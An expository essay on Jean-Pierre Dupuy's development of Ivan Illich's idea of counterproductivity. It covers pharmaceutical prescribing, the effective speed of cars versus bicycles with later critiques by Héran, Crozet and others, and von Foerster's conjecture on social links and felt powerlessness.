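# Jean-Pierre Dupuy: From Ivan Illich's Counterproductivity to the Ethics of Catastrophe

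## What Dupuy took from Illich: tools that defeat their own purpose

Jean-Pierre Dupuy (born 1941) is a French engineer and philosopher who writes on technology, economics and catastrophe. Much of his work develops an idea he took in the 1970s from Ivan Illich, a critic of industrial society. Illich argued that past a certain scale, an institution or tool obstructs its own purpose, and he called this counterproductivity. Dupuy helped formulate the idea and quantified it. He later extended it to subjects on which Illich wrote little, such as nanotechnology and, in a 2002 book, the problem of how to act before a disaster.

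Illich (1926–2002) was an Austrian-born Catholic priest who ran the Centro Intercultural de Documentación (CIDOC), a study centre in Cuernavaca, Mexico. According to *The Genius of Ivan Illich*, in the magazine First Things, he stopped exercising his priesthood after a Vatican inquisition in 1968, though he never renounced it, and then became famous for a rapid series of polemical books. They include *Deschooling Society* (1971), *Energy and Equity* (1973), *Medical Nemesis* (1975) and *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), which contains the general theory. Illich called a tool convivial if it leaves its user in command. *The Two Lives of Ivan Illich* (Fragnière, 2011) gives the example of a bicycle, which its owner may be unable to build but can ride and repair without instruction. The Swiss architect Jean Robert, in *Reflexiones sobre el concepto de contraproductividad*, traces the underlying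 thesis to a 1972 sentence in which Illich warned that, past certain limits, services would harm culture more than the production of goods had harmed nature. He was criticizing the Club of Rome, the group behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which by Robert's account wanted to limit the output of goods while expanding services. Illich objected that services disable people by doing things for them.

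Dupuy came to this from economics. He trained at the École Polytechnique, an elite engineering school in Paris, and later taught there. According to a note in his *La forma de lo sagrado* (2008), he founded the school's philosophical research group, CREA, in 1982 and also held a research post at Stanford. In the early 1970s he worked at CEREBE, a French research centre on well-being. Robert recalls that Dupuy helped Illich write the French version of *Medical Nemesis*. Dupuy also edited Illich's work for a French series, and wrote *L'Invasion pharmaceutique* with his colleague Serge Karsenty and *La Trahison de l'opulence* (1976) with Robert. A remark by the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster at Illich's seminar shaped Dupuy's later work on technology.

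Illich and Dupuy approached the same idea differently. In the sequel to Robert's essay, *Reflexiones sobre el concepto de contra-productividad. II. Controversias*, Illich recalls choosing between a mathematical theory, which a leading French mathematical economist had offered to help with, and an account that began with the experience of people caught in schools, traffic and hospitals. He chose the second. Robert describes Dupuy elsewhere in almost the same words as this economist, whom he does not name.

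### Two ways of producing the same thing

The theory starts from the idea that people can produce any use value (anything of use to someone, whether or not it has a price) in two ways. Dupuy's *The religious underpinnings of Ivan Illich's thought*, a paper for a conference in Oakland, California, distinguishes autonomous production, which people do for themselves or one another, from heteronomous production, in which professionals, industries or machines supply the same goods. People can learn by themselves in stimulating surroundings or pay a teacher. They can keep healthy by living actively or see a physician when they fall ill. They can walk or cycle through a place and so come to know it, or take motorized transport to get through it as quickly as possible.

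Dupuy does not consider heteronomous production harmful in itself. He calls schools indispensable for education and medicine for health. He is concerned with how the heteronomous and autonomous modes affect each other, and he notes that economic accounts treat them differently. A doctor's fee enters the national product, but nobody can in general measure what people do for their own health or add it to other values. The national product can therefore grow while people's own capacities shrink.

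Schooling, Illich's first major case, shows how the process is supposed to work. At first, outside supply strengthens autonomy, because a child who has been taught to read can learn alone for life. As schooling expands, however, employers begin to require certificates, workshops stop taking in untrained youngsters, and what people learn on their own no longer counts for much. Dupuy describes this stage as a reorganization of the physical, institutional and symbolic environment, and he places the critical threshold here. People who have fewer occasions to teach themselves lose the ability and the confidence to do so. They then demand more schooling, which is sensible for each family but collectively makes certificates still more necessary and closes off more of the alternatives.

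Counterproductivity differs from the more familiar problem of diminishing returns. Let *h* be the amount of heteronomous supply, *F(h)* its direct contribution to some purpose such as learning or health, and *A(h)* the contribution people make by their own efforts in surroundings that *h* has shaped. The total is *V(h) = F(h) + A(h)*. Under diminishing returns, *V* continues to rise, but each additional unit of *h* adds less than the one before. Counterproductivity occurs when *A* falls faster than *F* rises, so *V* declines and further supply leaves people with less of what they wanted. At low levels of *h*, *A* may rise along with *F*, which Dupuy calls "positive synergy".

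Counterproductivity also differs from ordinary side effects. Noise from a motorway damages the neighbours' sleep, not the drivers' mobility. A drug that poisons some of its users does damage health, but directly, without first weakening anyone's ability to stay well. Congestion is closer to counterproductivity, since each additional driver slows the others down. But Robert reports that at a meeting in Tokyo, the economist Edmond Malinvaud urged his colleagues to recognize counterproductivity as a law that goes further than congestion, because it includes the relation between people's own capacities and the substitutes for them.

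"Radical monopoly", another of Illich's terms, is different from counterproductivity. A kind of tool, rather than a single firm or brand, holds a radical monopoly when it has reshaped its surroundings so much that people can no longer do without it. Fragnière adds that people forget other methods are possible. Such dependence makes counterproductivity more likely but doesn't always lead to it. City dwellers, for example, cannot do without piped water, and they are much healthier for it.

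### The detour of production

Dupuy added an account of the reasoning that leads people into the trap. Making a detour of production means accepting a loss or delay now to reach a goal faster or more fully later. Saving to invest is a detour, and so is turning down a good opportunity to wait for a better one. Dupuy compares it to standing on a hill and having to go down before climbing a higher peak.

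Dupuy traces this picture of reason to the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716), who thought the ability to step back in order to leap further was distinctively human. In the *Theodicy*, Leibniz also used this idea to justify evil. He argued that God allows some evil because any world without it would have been worse overall, so what looks like pure loss to a finite creature is necessary for the good of the whole. Dupuy sees the same structure in economic calculation, which treats sacrifice as a cost of production and considers it rational to accept as much sacrifice as the greatest net gain requires. He draws a deliberate parallel with the sociologist Max Weber, who linked the spirit of capitalism to Calvinism.

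The danger is that people forget they are on a detour. In Dupuy's image, someone who steps back while facing the wrong way can mistake the retreat for progress. His main example is paid work. In economic theory work is a cost, and a sensible society would try to get the same results with less of it. Dupuy observes that in practice governments and voters treat work as the goal, defending products that wear out early, wasted energy and avoidable pollution by saying that they provide jobs. The example shows convincingly that people often argue this way, but it is weaker evidence that they are confused. A job also brings income and standing, and a worker who defends a wasteful factory may understand perfectly well that his society distributes both through jobs.

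Dupuy follows Illich in defining the industrial mode of production by the logic of the detour, which puts him in dispute with Marxists, who define capitalism by the relations between owners and workers. In *Industrialism or Capitalism?*, the Marxist economist Harry Cleaver writes that Illich criticizes industrialism, while he and other autonomist Marxists criticize capitalism. If they are right, counterproductivity depends on who profits from it as well as on the size of the tool. Dupuy's own study of medicine gives this view some support.

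### Prescriptions as signs

Dupuy described a self-defeating loop in medicine before he took up Illich's vocabulary. In May 1973 he published an article on drugs in the doctor-patient relationship in *La Santé coûte cher*, a special issue of the French journal *Projet*. The article does not mention Illich and draws on a CEREBE study he had written with Karsenty and two others.

The puzzle was why spending on medicines grew by 16 to 17 percent a year in current francs. More visits to doctors accounted for 6 to 7 points of this. Most of the rest, about 10 points, came from a rise in the average price of the drugs prescribed, as some 250 new products a year displaced cheaper ones. Few of the new products seem to have been real advances. Dupuy had no French data, but fewer than 5 percent of new medicines were major innovations according to American figures for 1948 to 1966.

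Dupuy thought doctors prescribed these drugs because a prescription works as a sign as well as a treatment. Patients bring anxiety and a wish for help along with their symptoms, but they mention only the symptoms, because society accepts illness only as a bodily accident. A hurried doctor who is paid per visit responds in the same terms, by writing a prescription. This takes little time and assures the patient that the doctor is attentive and competent. A long or unfamiliar prescription also reassures patients that they were right to come and could not have managed alone. The industry's explanation was that small chemical differences allow a doctor to fit the treatment to the patient, but Dupuy thought this credited general practitioners with an expertise they did not have. Critics of the industry said that advertising manipulated doctors, which he found equally unrealistic.

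General practitioners knew that aspirin worked, for example, but a doctor who prescribed something so old and ordinary risked looking indifferent. Patients cared about the difference between what the doctor prescribed and what the doctor could have prescribed. Each new drug therefore reduced the value of older ones as signs of the doctor's concern, even though their chemistry had not changed. Dupuy called this effect "psychological obsolescence". Laboratories had to innovate to make up for the lost value, but their new drugs then reduced the value of the existing ones again. Each firm was acting in its own interest given what its rivals did, but all of them would have gained from stopping together.

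Dupuy took the analysis further in *L'Invasion pharmaceutique*, his book with Karsenty. In *Medicina, salud y sociedad* (Gorz, 1980), a 1974 commentary on that book and *Medical Nemesis*, the philosopher André Gorz singles out Dupuy and Karsenty's account of the complicity between doctor and patient, neither of whom is entirely fooled. Dupuy and Karsenty also see illness as a kind of strike. Gorz concludes that exhausted workers fall ill because they cannot simply tell the foreman that they have had enough, and the doctor then treats the symptoms and sends them back to the job that caused them. Gorz also reports Dupuy's explanation of why politicians neglect prevention. People whom a preventive measure has kept well do not know that it helped them, so they thank nobody, whereas patients in a new hospital have names, families and votes.

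This is a persuasive account of waste, but it doesn't establish counterproductivity in the strict sense, because Dupuy shows that spending grew faster than pharmacological progress without showing that health declined. He insisted that drugs have real effects, and he quoted a doctor's reminder that antibiotics had made tubercular meningitis in children, once fatal, a curable disease. His remedies, which included better psychological training for doctors and a different way of paying them, changed the rules of practice rather than reducing the amount of medicine. They fit Cleaver's view that the incentives matter more than the scale.

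### Finding the threshold

Illich went much further, claiming (in Gorz's summary) that medicine had for about ten years been making more people ill than it cured. The evidence that Gorz assembled does not establish this. One table gives life expectancy as 69 years in Jamaica, with 4.9 doctors per 10,000 people, and 70 in the United States, with 15.6. Taken at face value, these figures show diminishing returns, but counterproductivity would require life expectancy to fall as the number of doctors rises. Gorz also cites a month-long hospital strike in Israel, during which admissions fell by 85 percent and the death rate reached its lowest level. That does suggest a decline in *V*, but a month is far too short for people to recover a lost capacity to look after themselves. Postponed operations and the direct harms of treatment are likelier explanations. Later evidence also counts against Illich's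 claim. Life expectancy in France has risen by roughly ten years since the early 1970s, partly because of better treatment of heart disease, which Gorz thought medicine could do little about.

The general theory is harder to refute than the medical claim, which is a weakness. Dupuy writes of "certain critical thresholds" but gives no rule for locating them. His account implies that no single quantity of supply could be the threshold, since what matters is whether people's surroundings still leave them room to act for themselves, and that will differ between a village and a suburb. He also holds that autonomous production cannot be measured, which means that nobody can observe *A(h)*. Robert, a sympathetic witness, came to think that the concept had covered too much. He writes that there had been a sharp, specific criticism of each of schools, traffic and hospitals, that applying a single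 scheme to all of them weakened those criticisms, and that from the 1980s Illich stopped giving counterproductivity the leading place.

Economists have a more direct objection: detours are often worthwhile. In the 1880s, Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk based a theory of capital on the idea that roundabout methods take longer but generally yield more. Piped water, vaccination and primary schooling are all long detours through engineers and professionals, and few people would give them up. The French economist Denis Clerc discussed the uses and limits of the concept of counterproductivity in *Actualité d'Ivan Illich* (2010), an issue of the journal *Esprit*, and used his title to ask whether Illich was himself a "counterproductive" thinker.

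Illich and Dupuy can accept all of this, since they condemn only detours past the threshold. But this reply is weak if the only sign that a detour has passed the threshold is that it has failed. Every success would then be classed as below the threshold and every failure as above it, so no observation could count as evidence against the theory. To avoid this circular reasoning, a defender has to specify the purpose and the measure in advance, then show that the total falls as supply grows and that people's loss of capacity is the cause. Transport, where Dupuy calculated the effective speed of a car, is the most promising place to try this because travel has units that everyone accepts.

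## The effective speed of a car: the calculation and its critics

Illich's best-known example of counterproductivity is the car. In *Energy and Equity* he wrote that the typical American man devotes more than 1,600 hours a year to his car and travels 7,500 miles in it, which comes to less than five miles an hour. The hours include driving, waiting in traffic, looking for a parking space, and working to pay for the car, its fuel, insurance, tolls and fines. Illich did not say how many hours went to each item, and his distance varies between editions; the French one, *Énergie et équité* (Illich, 1975), gives 10,000 kilometres, about a sixth less than 7,500 miles. He concluded that people in countries without a transport industry move just as fast on foot, while giving 3 to 8 percent of their society's time to travel instead of 28 percent.

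The idea of counting the hours worked to pay for a journey is much older. Tranter (2004), in *Effective Speeds*, a report for the Australian government, traces it to Henry David Thoreau. In *Walden* (1854), Thoreau argued that he could walk to Fitchburg sooner than a man who first had to earn the train fare.

### Turning money into hours

Dupuy took the principle of the calculation from Illich and applied it to France with Y. Debouverie at CEREBE. They published the results in *Le Monde* on 23 July 1974 with little comment because they wanted readers to offer their own interpretations. Dupuy explained the method a year later in an annex to Illich's French edition.

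Transport economists compare ways of travelling by their "generalized cost", the money a journey costs plus its duration converted into money, usually at the traveller's hourly income. Dupuy instead converted the money into time. He divided it by hourly income to get hours of work, then added the hours of travel to get generalized time. Distance divided by generalized time is generalized speed, which English-language authors call effective speed. If someone who earns €10 an hour drives 20 km in half an hour at a cost of €5, the generalized cost is €10, the generalized time is one hour and the generalized speed is 20 km/h, half the car's average speed on the road. Generalized time is generalized cost divided by hourly income, so an economist who uses one has no formal reason to reject the other.

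On the money side, the study counted the driving licence and the purchase price, both spread over several years, along with road tax, insurance and garaging. It added fuel, oil, tyres, servicing, repairs, parking, tolls, fines and accessories. To estimate travel time, Debouverie and Dupuy split the average annual mileage into commuting, business, holiday and leisure trips, and applied separate speeds for open roads and for towns of different sizes at busy and quiet hours. They also allowed for time spent on maintenance, in traffic jams, buying petrol and in hospital. The bicycle went through the same calculation. These are the results for 1967, in km/h:

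| Occupation | Bicycle | Citroën 2CV (economy) | Simca 1301 (mid-range) | Citroën DS 21 (luxury) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior executive, Paris | 14 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Office employee, medium-sized town | 13 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Semi-skilled worker, medium-sized town | 13 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Farm worker, rural commune | 12 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

No car has a higher effective speed than the bicycle, and only the Parisian executive matches it by car. Speeds fall from top to bottom because lower-paid workers need more hours to pay for the same car, and from left to right because the extra work needed to pay for a better car takes more time than the car saves on the road.

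Dupuy also described a foreman in a medium-sized town who drove a Peugeot 404 for 15,500 km a year. The car took 1,550 hours of his time, or more than four hours a day, so his generalized speed was 10 km/h. The number of hours looks high. If he averaged about 31 km/h on the road, which is plausible for 1967, he drove for 500 hours and spent most of the other 1,050 earning the money. A full working year in France was then about 2,080 hours, so paying for the car would have taken roughly half of it. A farm worker who drove a DS the same distance at a generalized speed of 4 km/h would have needed 3,875 hours, far more than any farm worker could have worked, so the 4 km/h figure shows how far the car was out of his reach.

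### "My car saves me time"

Many readers of *Le Monde* replied that the figures must be wrong, because their cars saved them a lot of time every day and they could not manage without them. Dupuy thought these readers could be right about their cars without the calculation being wrong, and he explained the assumptions behind the result in the annex to Illich's book.

The calculation assumes that people can exchange working time for travelling time, which they usually cannot do in the short run. An employee who starts cycling home may need less money, but he cannot leave the office two hours early as a result. While his home, job and working hours stay the same, a fast car is valuable to him even if it is expensive. The driver is therefore right that his car saves him time on tonight's journey, but Dupuy was comparing the driver's life with one in which these constraints did not exist.

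The calculation also counts an hour of work the same as an hour of travel. Dupuy imagined someone who spends three and a half hours a day working to pay for a car and half an hour driving it. By bicycle, the same trips might take three hours of riding and half an hour of work. The bicycle would save half an hour a day, but Dupuy doubted that anyone would put up with it. He called both work and travel "tribute time", which people give up only to obtain the means for something else. But work also gives people a place in society, and a large gross income brings standing even if much of it is spent on getting to work. Most people do not see earning 100 and spending 40 on transport as the same as earning 60 and spending nothing on it.

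In his Oakland paper, Dupuy used this to criticize drivers. He argued that everyone would find it absurd if the French gave up their cars and made every trip by bicycle, including holidays on a distant coast, yet they see nothing absurd in spending a good part of their time working to pay for the means of getting to work. He defended giving work time and travel time equal weight by saying that this only follows economic reasoning, in which neither work nor transport is supposed to be an end in itself.

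The weighting supports his conclusion less than it may appear to. Litman (2023) writes in *Not So Fast*, a report by a Canadian transport institute, that planners typically value travel time at 35 to 60 percent of wages. If an hour on the road counts as half an hour of work, the car in Dupuy's example takes the equivalent of 3.75 hours of work and the bicycle only 2. The car is better only if an hour of travel is more than 1.2 times as burdensome as an hour of work. That is easy to believe of a long ride in the rain, or for someone who is old or ill, but not of every journey. The example therefore supports the bicycle for many trips, but it does not show that people who refuse to cycle for three hours a day are confused.

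As a last qualification, Dupuy attributed the spread-out city to the land market and to the size and location of towns and workplaces, rather than to cars. But cars make the distances tolerable, which removes a limit that would otherwise have stopped the spread. He compared transport to a prosthesis that people need in order to live in a dispersed city, and that also allows the city to disperse further. People who cannot afford transport are left worse off than before. Planners make matters worse by measuring how much people value time in the present city and using the result to justify faster roads, which then change both the city and how much people value time.

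Dupuy's best answer to the driver is that the car does save him time, but over distances that cars helped to impose. Here the argument also comes closest to counterproductivity as Illich meant it, because people lose the ability to reach things on foot. Generalized speed does not measure that loss, since it counts every kilometre in the car's favour, including those driven only because the shops have moved away.

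### Héran's formula

The French transport economist Frédéric Héran, who specializes in walking and cycling, re-examined the calculation and found that the car had overtaken the bicycle. Héran (2014), in *Automobile versus bicyclette*, uses this formula:

generalized speed = 1 / (1/*V* + *k*/*w*)

Here *V* is the average speed in kilometres per hour, *k* is the cost per kilometre for each person carried, and *w* is the hourly wage. It takes 1/*V* hours to travel one kilometre and *k*/*w* hours of work to pay for it. Their sum is the generalized time per kilometre, and dividing one by this sum gives the speed. Héran's estimates for France, with money in 2012 euros, are as follows:

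| | Car, 1967 | Car, 2012 | Bicycle, 1967 | Bicycle, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed *V* (km/h) | 30.8 | 40.0 | 14.4 | 15.0 |
| Hourly wage *w* (€) | 5.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 13.0 |
| Cost per km *k* (€) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Generalized speed (km/h) | 14.4 | 22.6 | 12.2 | 13.0 |

In 1967 a kilometre by car took just under two minutes of driving and 2.2 minutes of work to pay for it. By 2012 it took 1.5 minutes of driving and 1.2 of work, while a kilometre by bicycle took four minutes of riding and 0.6 of work. The car's generalized speed had risen by 57 percent, which the English version, Héran's *About the effective speed of transport modes*, misprints as 101 percent. Higher wages contributed more to the rise than faster traffic did. With 2012 wages and costs but 1967 traffic speeds, the car would have reached 19 km/h, compared with 16 km/h if only traffic speeds had changed.

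Héran also corrected the method. CEREBE had taken its costs from a motoring magazine, *L'Auto-Journal*, which assumed a new car, but most French buyers choose a second-hand one and many do their own repairs. Héran instead divided everything French households spend on cars by the total distance they travel in them. He then divided the cost among the occupants, who averaged about 1.5 per car in 1967. CEREBE had allowed for passengers indirectly, by using household rather than personal income. Overall, Héran's estimate of the cost per person is about a third lower than CEREBE's.

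Héran's figures for 1967 do not fit Dupuy's table. He labels them as CEREBE's estimates, but his 14.4 km/h for the car is higher than the speed of any car in the table. It also makes the car faster than the bicycle, although he writes in the same chapter that the car was then level or behind. The ranking for that year depends heavily on costs. If the car's cost per kilometre were 50% higher, enough to undo a reduction of one third, its effective speed would fall to 11.5 km/h, below the bicycle's. The result for 2012 is much more secure, since the car's cost would have to rise from 25 to 67 cents a kilometre before the two speeds were equal.

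In *Impossible de dépasser 30 kilomètres/heure en voiture !*, the physicist Pablo Jensen reached the same conclusion with less favourable assumptions. He uses a cost of 38 cents a kilometre and a wage of €12 an hour. A ten-kilometre drive at 40 km/h then takes 15 minutes on the road and 19 minutes of work to pay for it, for a generalized speed of 17.6 km/h, against 12.2 km/h for a bicycle. In traffic moving at 20 km/h, Jensen's car would do no better than the bicycle. On Héran's 2012 figures, the car's generalized speed is lower than the bicycle's when the car averages less than about 17 km/h on the road.

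Meanwhile, Dupuy kept repeating the original result, but with a lower speed. The Oakland paper gives the generalized speed of French drivers as "a little more than four miles an hour", or about 7 km/h. In the 1975 table, nine of the twelve car entries are 8 km/h or higher, including 10 for the foreman. The later figure is closer to Illich's American one than to Dupuy's own French ones.

In his 2002 book on catastrophe, Dupuy added that he had gone back to the data and concluded that the situation was probably worse than twenty years earlier. He was almost certainly wrong, even if he meant that total hours had grown because people drove much further, which would be compatible with a higher speed. At 22.6 km/h, a person would have to drive about 33,000 km a year to use up four hours a day. The average French person travels a little over 14,000 km a year by all means of transport, according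 to the economist Yves Crozet in *Économie de la vitesse* (Crozet, 2017).

### When a faster vehicle is slower

Héran concludes from the formula that a driver always gains by going faster, though by less and less. As *V* rises, 1/*V* approaches zero and generalized speed approaches *w*/*k*, the distance a driver can pay for with an hour's wage. Generalized speed cannot exceed this limit, however fast the car, because the driver still has to pay for each kilometre. For the average French driver in 2012, the limit was 52 km/h.

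The conclusion holds only if *k* stays the same. Going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 18 seconds per kilometre, which is worth 6.5 cents at €13 an hour. If the faster car costs more than 6.5 cents extra per kilometre, its driver loses time overall. Going from 90 to 100 km/h saves time worth only 1.4 cents per kilometre. Héran acknowledges that owners of powerful, expensive cars have lower generalized speeds than people on the same income with cheaper ones, as Dupuy's figures for the DS had shown.

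Concorde is an extreme case. Crozet calculates that a return ticket from Paris to New York cost about €1 per kilometre in 2001. Someone on the French minimum wage would have had a generalized speed of about 6 km/h on Concorde, which flew at 2,000 km/h, compared with 104 km/h on an ordinary jet flying at 800 km/h. Even a passenger earning twenty times the minimum wage would have had a generalized speed of only 113 km/h on Concorde, compared with 600 km/h on the ordinary jet. Crozet thinks this helps to explain why supersonic travel failed commercially. He accepts Illich's criticism for some car journeys but accuses him of turning a local truth into a universal law. A minimum-wage driver who averages 20 km/h in Paris has a generalized speed of 13.3 km/h, no better than a cyclist's, but the same person driving between towns at 50 km/h with a passenger has a generalized speed of about 30 km/h.

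Tranter found a similar pattern among cars in Canberra. For a driver on average full-time earnings who covers 15,000 km a year, a Toyota Landcruiser has a generalized speed of 12.8 km/h, a Holden Monaro sports car 14.6 and a small Hyundai Getz 23.1, compared with 21.3 for the bus and 18.1 for the bicycle. Raising the Monaro's average speed on the road from 45 to 55 km/h adds only 0.9 km/h to its generalized speed, whereas the same improvement for the bus adds 6.9. This is a good argument for spending public money on faster buses. The comparison with the bicycle is weaker, because it assumes a fit cyclist who rides about 41 km every day and a motorist who drives a fairly new car alone. Héran thinks Tranter's car costs should be about 40 percent lower, and with that change every car except the Landcruiser would have a higher generalized speed than the bicycle.

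More recent American figures again show the class differences in Dupuy's table. Litman considers a worker on $15 an hour who spends $5,000 a year on a car and drives it 4,000 miles. On his assumptions, this worker's generalized speed is about 8 miles an hour, compared with about 11 by bicycle or public transport. A worker on $35 an hour who drives 12,000 miles for $7,000 reaches nearly 18. Part of the gap comes from mileage rather than pay. If the lower-paid worker also drove 12,000 miles for $7,000, the speed would be almost 13, faster than by bicycle. Distance drops out of Héran's formula only because he takes the cost per kilometre as given. In practice, much of a car's cost is fixed, so people who drive little pay more for each kilometre. Once they own a car, they also have a reason to use it for everything.

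### Longer distances and the optimal speed

Evidence on how people use faster transport supports Dupuy's point about distance better than his speed table does. Crozet reports that daily travel time has stayed roughly constant over the long run, a regularity named after the transport researcher Yacov Zahavi, and that people have used almost all the gains in speed to travel further. Americans covered about 4 km a day in 1880 and nearly 80 by the end of the twentieth century. Munch (2024) writes in *Le Monde* that in France the distance travelled per person has grown tenfold to 44 km a day, and speeds have risen by about as much, to 42 km/h. People there still travel for about an hour a day. These figures contradict Illich's claim that the time a society spends on transport rises in proportion to the speed of its fastest public vehicles. They fit Dupuy's account, in which people use the time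 saved to travel further.

Defenders of fast transport, however, say that it gives people a wider choice of jobs, shops and friends. Héran replies that people make no more trips than before, only longer ones. This is not fully convincing, since a better job or a specialist hospital may be worth the extra distance. His point about density is stronger. People in the outer suburbs travel faster than people in the centre, but can reach only a half to a third as many destinations in the same time.

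Héran rejects the original argument against speed but tries to save Illich's idea of a threshold by adding the harm that cars do to others. Noise, pollution, accidents and the space a car needs all grow steeply at high speeds. In his English paper, Héran suggests replacing the constant *k* with a social cost of the form *a*/*V* + *bV* + *cV*². The first term covers harms that are worst in slow traffic, such as congestion, and the others cover harms that grow with speed. Generalized speed then rises to a maximum and falls. The maximum occurs where (*w* + *a*)/*V*² = *b* + 2*cV*, when the time saved by going slightly faster no longer makes up for the added harm.

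This shows that a threshold can exist but not where it is. Héran puts it at around 30 km/h in towns, close to the 25 km/h that Illich gave as the speed beyond which vehicles cause a growing shortage of time. But he has not estimated *a*, *b* and *c*, and says that doing so for a city is practically impossible. In the English paper he allows that the best speed may not be much lower than present speeds. The equation also implies that the threshold rises with wages, unless the value people put on the harms rises too. The threshold would then depend on a society's wealth and preferences as well as on the human body, to which Illich tied it. Crozet has since taken up the same idea in *La vitesse généralisée sociale* (2023), which recommends that public policy use a generalized speed that includes social and environmental costs.

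Most of the harms Héran lists, such as noise and pollution, are ordinary side effects, but two come closer to counterproductivity. Urban sprawl puts destinations out of walking distance, and busy roads are hard to cross on foot, which cuts neighbourhoods off from each other. If this loss of autonomy is real, slower traffic should reverse some of it. Héran cites Berlin, one of the cities that introduced 30 km/h zones early and widely, where the bicycle's share of trips rose from 2 percent in 1974 to 13 percent in 2008. Cycle lanes and changing tastes may account for part of the increase, but this is the kind of evidence needed to support the theory of counterproductivity, and Dupuy's table could not provide it.

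## Technology that seems to run by itself: from von Foerster's conjecture to nanotechnology

In Dupuy's account, the spread-out city makes people need cars. Nobody chose that city, and Dupuy wanted to know how people can produce something together and still experience it as an outside force. His answer came from a remark he says Heinz von Foerster made in 1976 at Illich's seminar in Cuernavaca.

Von Foerster (1911–2002) was a Viennese physicist who emigrated to the United States and founded second-order cybernetics. Cybernetics studies control and communication in machines and living things, and the second-order version includes the observer in the system under study. In the questionnaire *Et l'Ouphipo fut* (Dupuy, 2009), Dupuy named Illich as a master and von Foerster as one of his peers in philosophy.

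Chavalarias (2015), in *Rencontre improbable entre von Foerster et Snowden*, quotes the remark at length. Von Foerster told Illich that the idea of counterproductivity described a circular relation between a whole, such as a human community, and its individuals, who are linked to one another and to the whole. The links between individuals can be more or less rigid, or "trivial" in von Foerster's technical term. The more trivial they are, the less an observer who already knows how the others behave learns from any one person's behaviour.

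Ten commuters each choose between two roads every morning. If they all toss coins, an observer who knows nine of the choices knows nothing about the tenth. Learning it provides one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If they all follow the same traffic bulletin, the observer can infer the tenth choice from the other nine, so learning it adds no information. Conditional entropy measures how much is still to be learned, and the closer it is to zero, the more trivial the links.

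Von Foerster's conjecture is that the more trivial the links are, the more the whole will seem to its members to have a momentum of its own, beyond their control. This sounds paradoxical because rigid links make a system easier for an outside observer to understand. Someone who hears the traffic bulletin can predict that the recommended road will jam. But each driver in the jam knows that it would have formed without him, although it consists entirely of drivers who reacted as he did. In the English version of Chavalarias's article, *The unlikely encounter between von Foerster and Snowden* (2016), the members of such a group "feel powerless to steer or redirect its course".

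Dupuy later worked on a proof with the mathematician Moshe Koppel and the biophysicist Henri Atlan. *Von-Foerster's conjecture* (Koppel, Atlan and Dupuy, 1987) states the idea formally and proves it by applying information theory to probabilistic automata, abstract machines that move between states with set probabilities. The proof establishes how certain formal quantities are related, but it cannot show that commuters or investors behave like the automata, or that people feel powerless when a particular quantity is low.

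The direction of the links matters too. If nine commuters copy the tenth, each commuter's choice can be inferred from the others', so the links are completely trivial, yet the tenth commuter controls the whole group. To explain why nobody feels in control, the conjecture needs a further condition, such as that people imitate one another without a leader.

It is also doubtful that von Foerster deserves credit for the conjecture. In *Estrangement of Meaning in a Wealth of Information* (2025), the sociologist Fabian Muniesa reports that he could not find it in von Foerster's published work. He says the book to which Dupuy refers his readers discusses what an experimenter learns by turning an unpredictable machine into a predictable one, but not alienation. Muniesa concludes that the idea is entirely Dupuy's. He is probably right about the developed theory, but the lack of a publication is weak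 evidence that von Foerster never made the remark in conversation. Dupuy published his account of that conversation in 1982, and von Foerster, who remained his friend, lived for another twenty years and could have disputed it.

### Two identical networks and a music market

Chavalarias illustrates the conjecture with two identical social networks, A and B, which open on the same day with one user each. Users invite new people, who always accept and join the same network as the person who invited them. Every user is equally likely to send the next invitation. If the first invitation comes from A, then A has two users and B has one, so the next invitation is twice as likely to come from A as from B.

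Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. After two invitations there are four users, and A has one, two or three of them, each with a probability of one third. This pattern continues as the networks grow, so every final market share between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely. In any one run, however, the share soon settles because each new user changes it less. In the simulation Chavalarias presents, A's share fluctuates at first and then stabilizes at around 80 percent. An analyst who saw only this run might conclude that A was the better product.

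In this example, an outside observer cannot usefully predict A's final share before the first invitation. If A has 80 of the first 100 users, the observer can predict that its final share will almost certainly lie between about 70 and 90 percent. But any user who knows the rule and the current numbers can make the same forecast, so being outside the system gives the observer no advantage here.

In the urn model, imitation gives each person more influence rather than making individuals powerless. If the hundredth user joins A rather than B, A's expected final share rises by one percentage point, because that user will invite others, who will invite others in turn. If newcomers instead chose by tossing a coin, the hundredth user's choice would make almost no difference to a network that ended up with a million members. Still, nobody can foresee which way the chain of invitations will go. The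 urn is a good model of how an accident can come to look like destiny, but the conjecture claims more than that.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in *Science* in 2006, which Chavalarias uses as a test. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to songs by unknown bands, rate them from one to five and download them. Some participants had no information about other people's downloads. Others saw the number of downloads beside each song, listed in random order, and a third group saw the songs ranked by downloads. The researchers ran each version several times with separate groups.

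The more participants knew about one another's choices, the more they seemed to agree, so the hits in any one group looked predictable in retrospect. But the groups agreed on different songs, and the differences between them grew as social influence increased. Paul Ormerod and Kristin Glass reanalysed the data in 2010 and found that where influence was strong, a small part of the download history was enough to predict how a run would end.

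Chavalarias considers the two studies together the first experimental confirmation of the theorem. They support his claim that social influence makes the outcome harder to predict beforehand and easier to predict soon after the start. But this claim is about when a prediction is made, so it does not test the conjecture's comparison between two points of view. Downloads and ratings also do not measure how much control people feel they have. A closer test would vary the strength of social influence and ask participants how much they thought they could affect the chart.

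### Who stands outside?

In 1976 hardly anyone could observe a whole society from outside. Chavalarias thinks internet companies and intelligence agencies now come close, because people leave records of so much of what they do. Recommendation systems also make the links more rigid by suggesting to each person what similar people have chosen. By his figures, 60 percent of purchases on Netflix followed a recommendation. Von Foerster had warned about such methods in 1972: "Trivialization is a dangerous panacea when man applies it to himself."

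This changes the political meaning of the conjecture. If a company can see the whole pattern and adjust the rankings, users may feel that no one can control events when the company can. Muniesa describes the same imbalance by comparing a bazaar with an electronic auction. In the bazaar, traders can make sense of what is happening around them, but an economist finds the exchange hard to model. In the auction, an algorithm sorts anonymous bids and the economist sees everything, but the bidders have lost most of what made the exchange meaningful to them. A craft workshop and an assembly line differ in the same way. Muniesa calls the interpretive power of the idea debatable and finds something "nastily robotic" about it, but he thinks platforms have remade society to resemble it.

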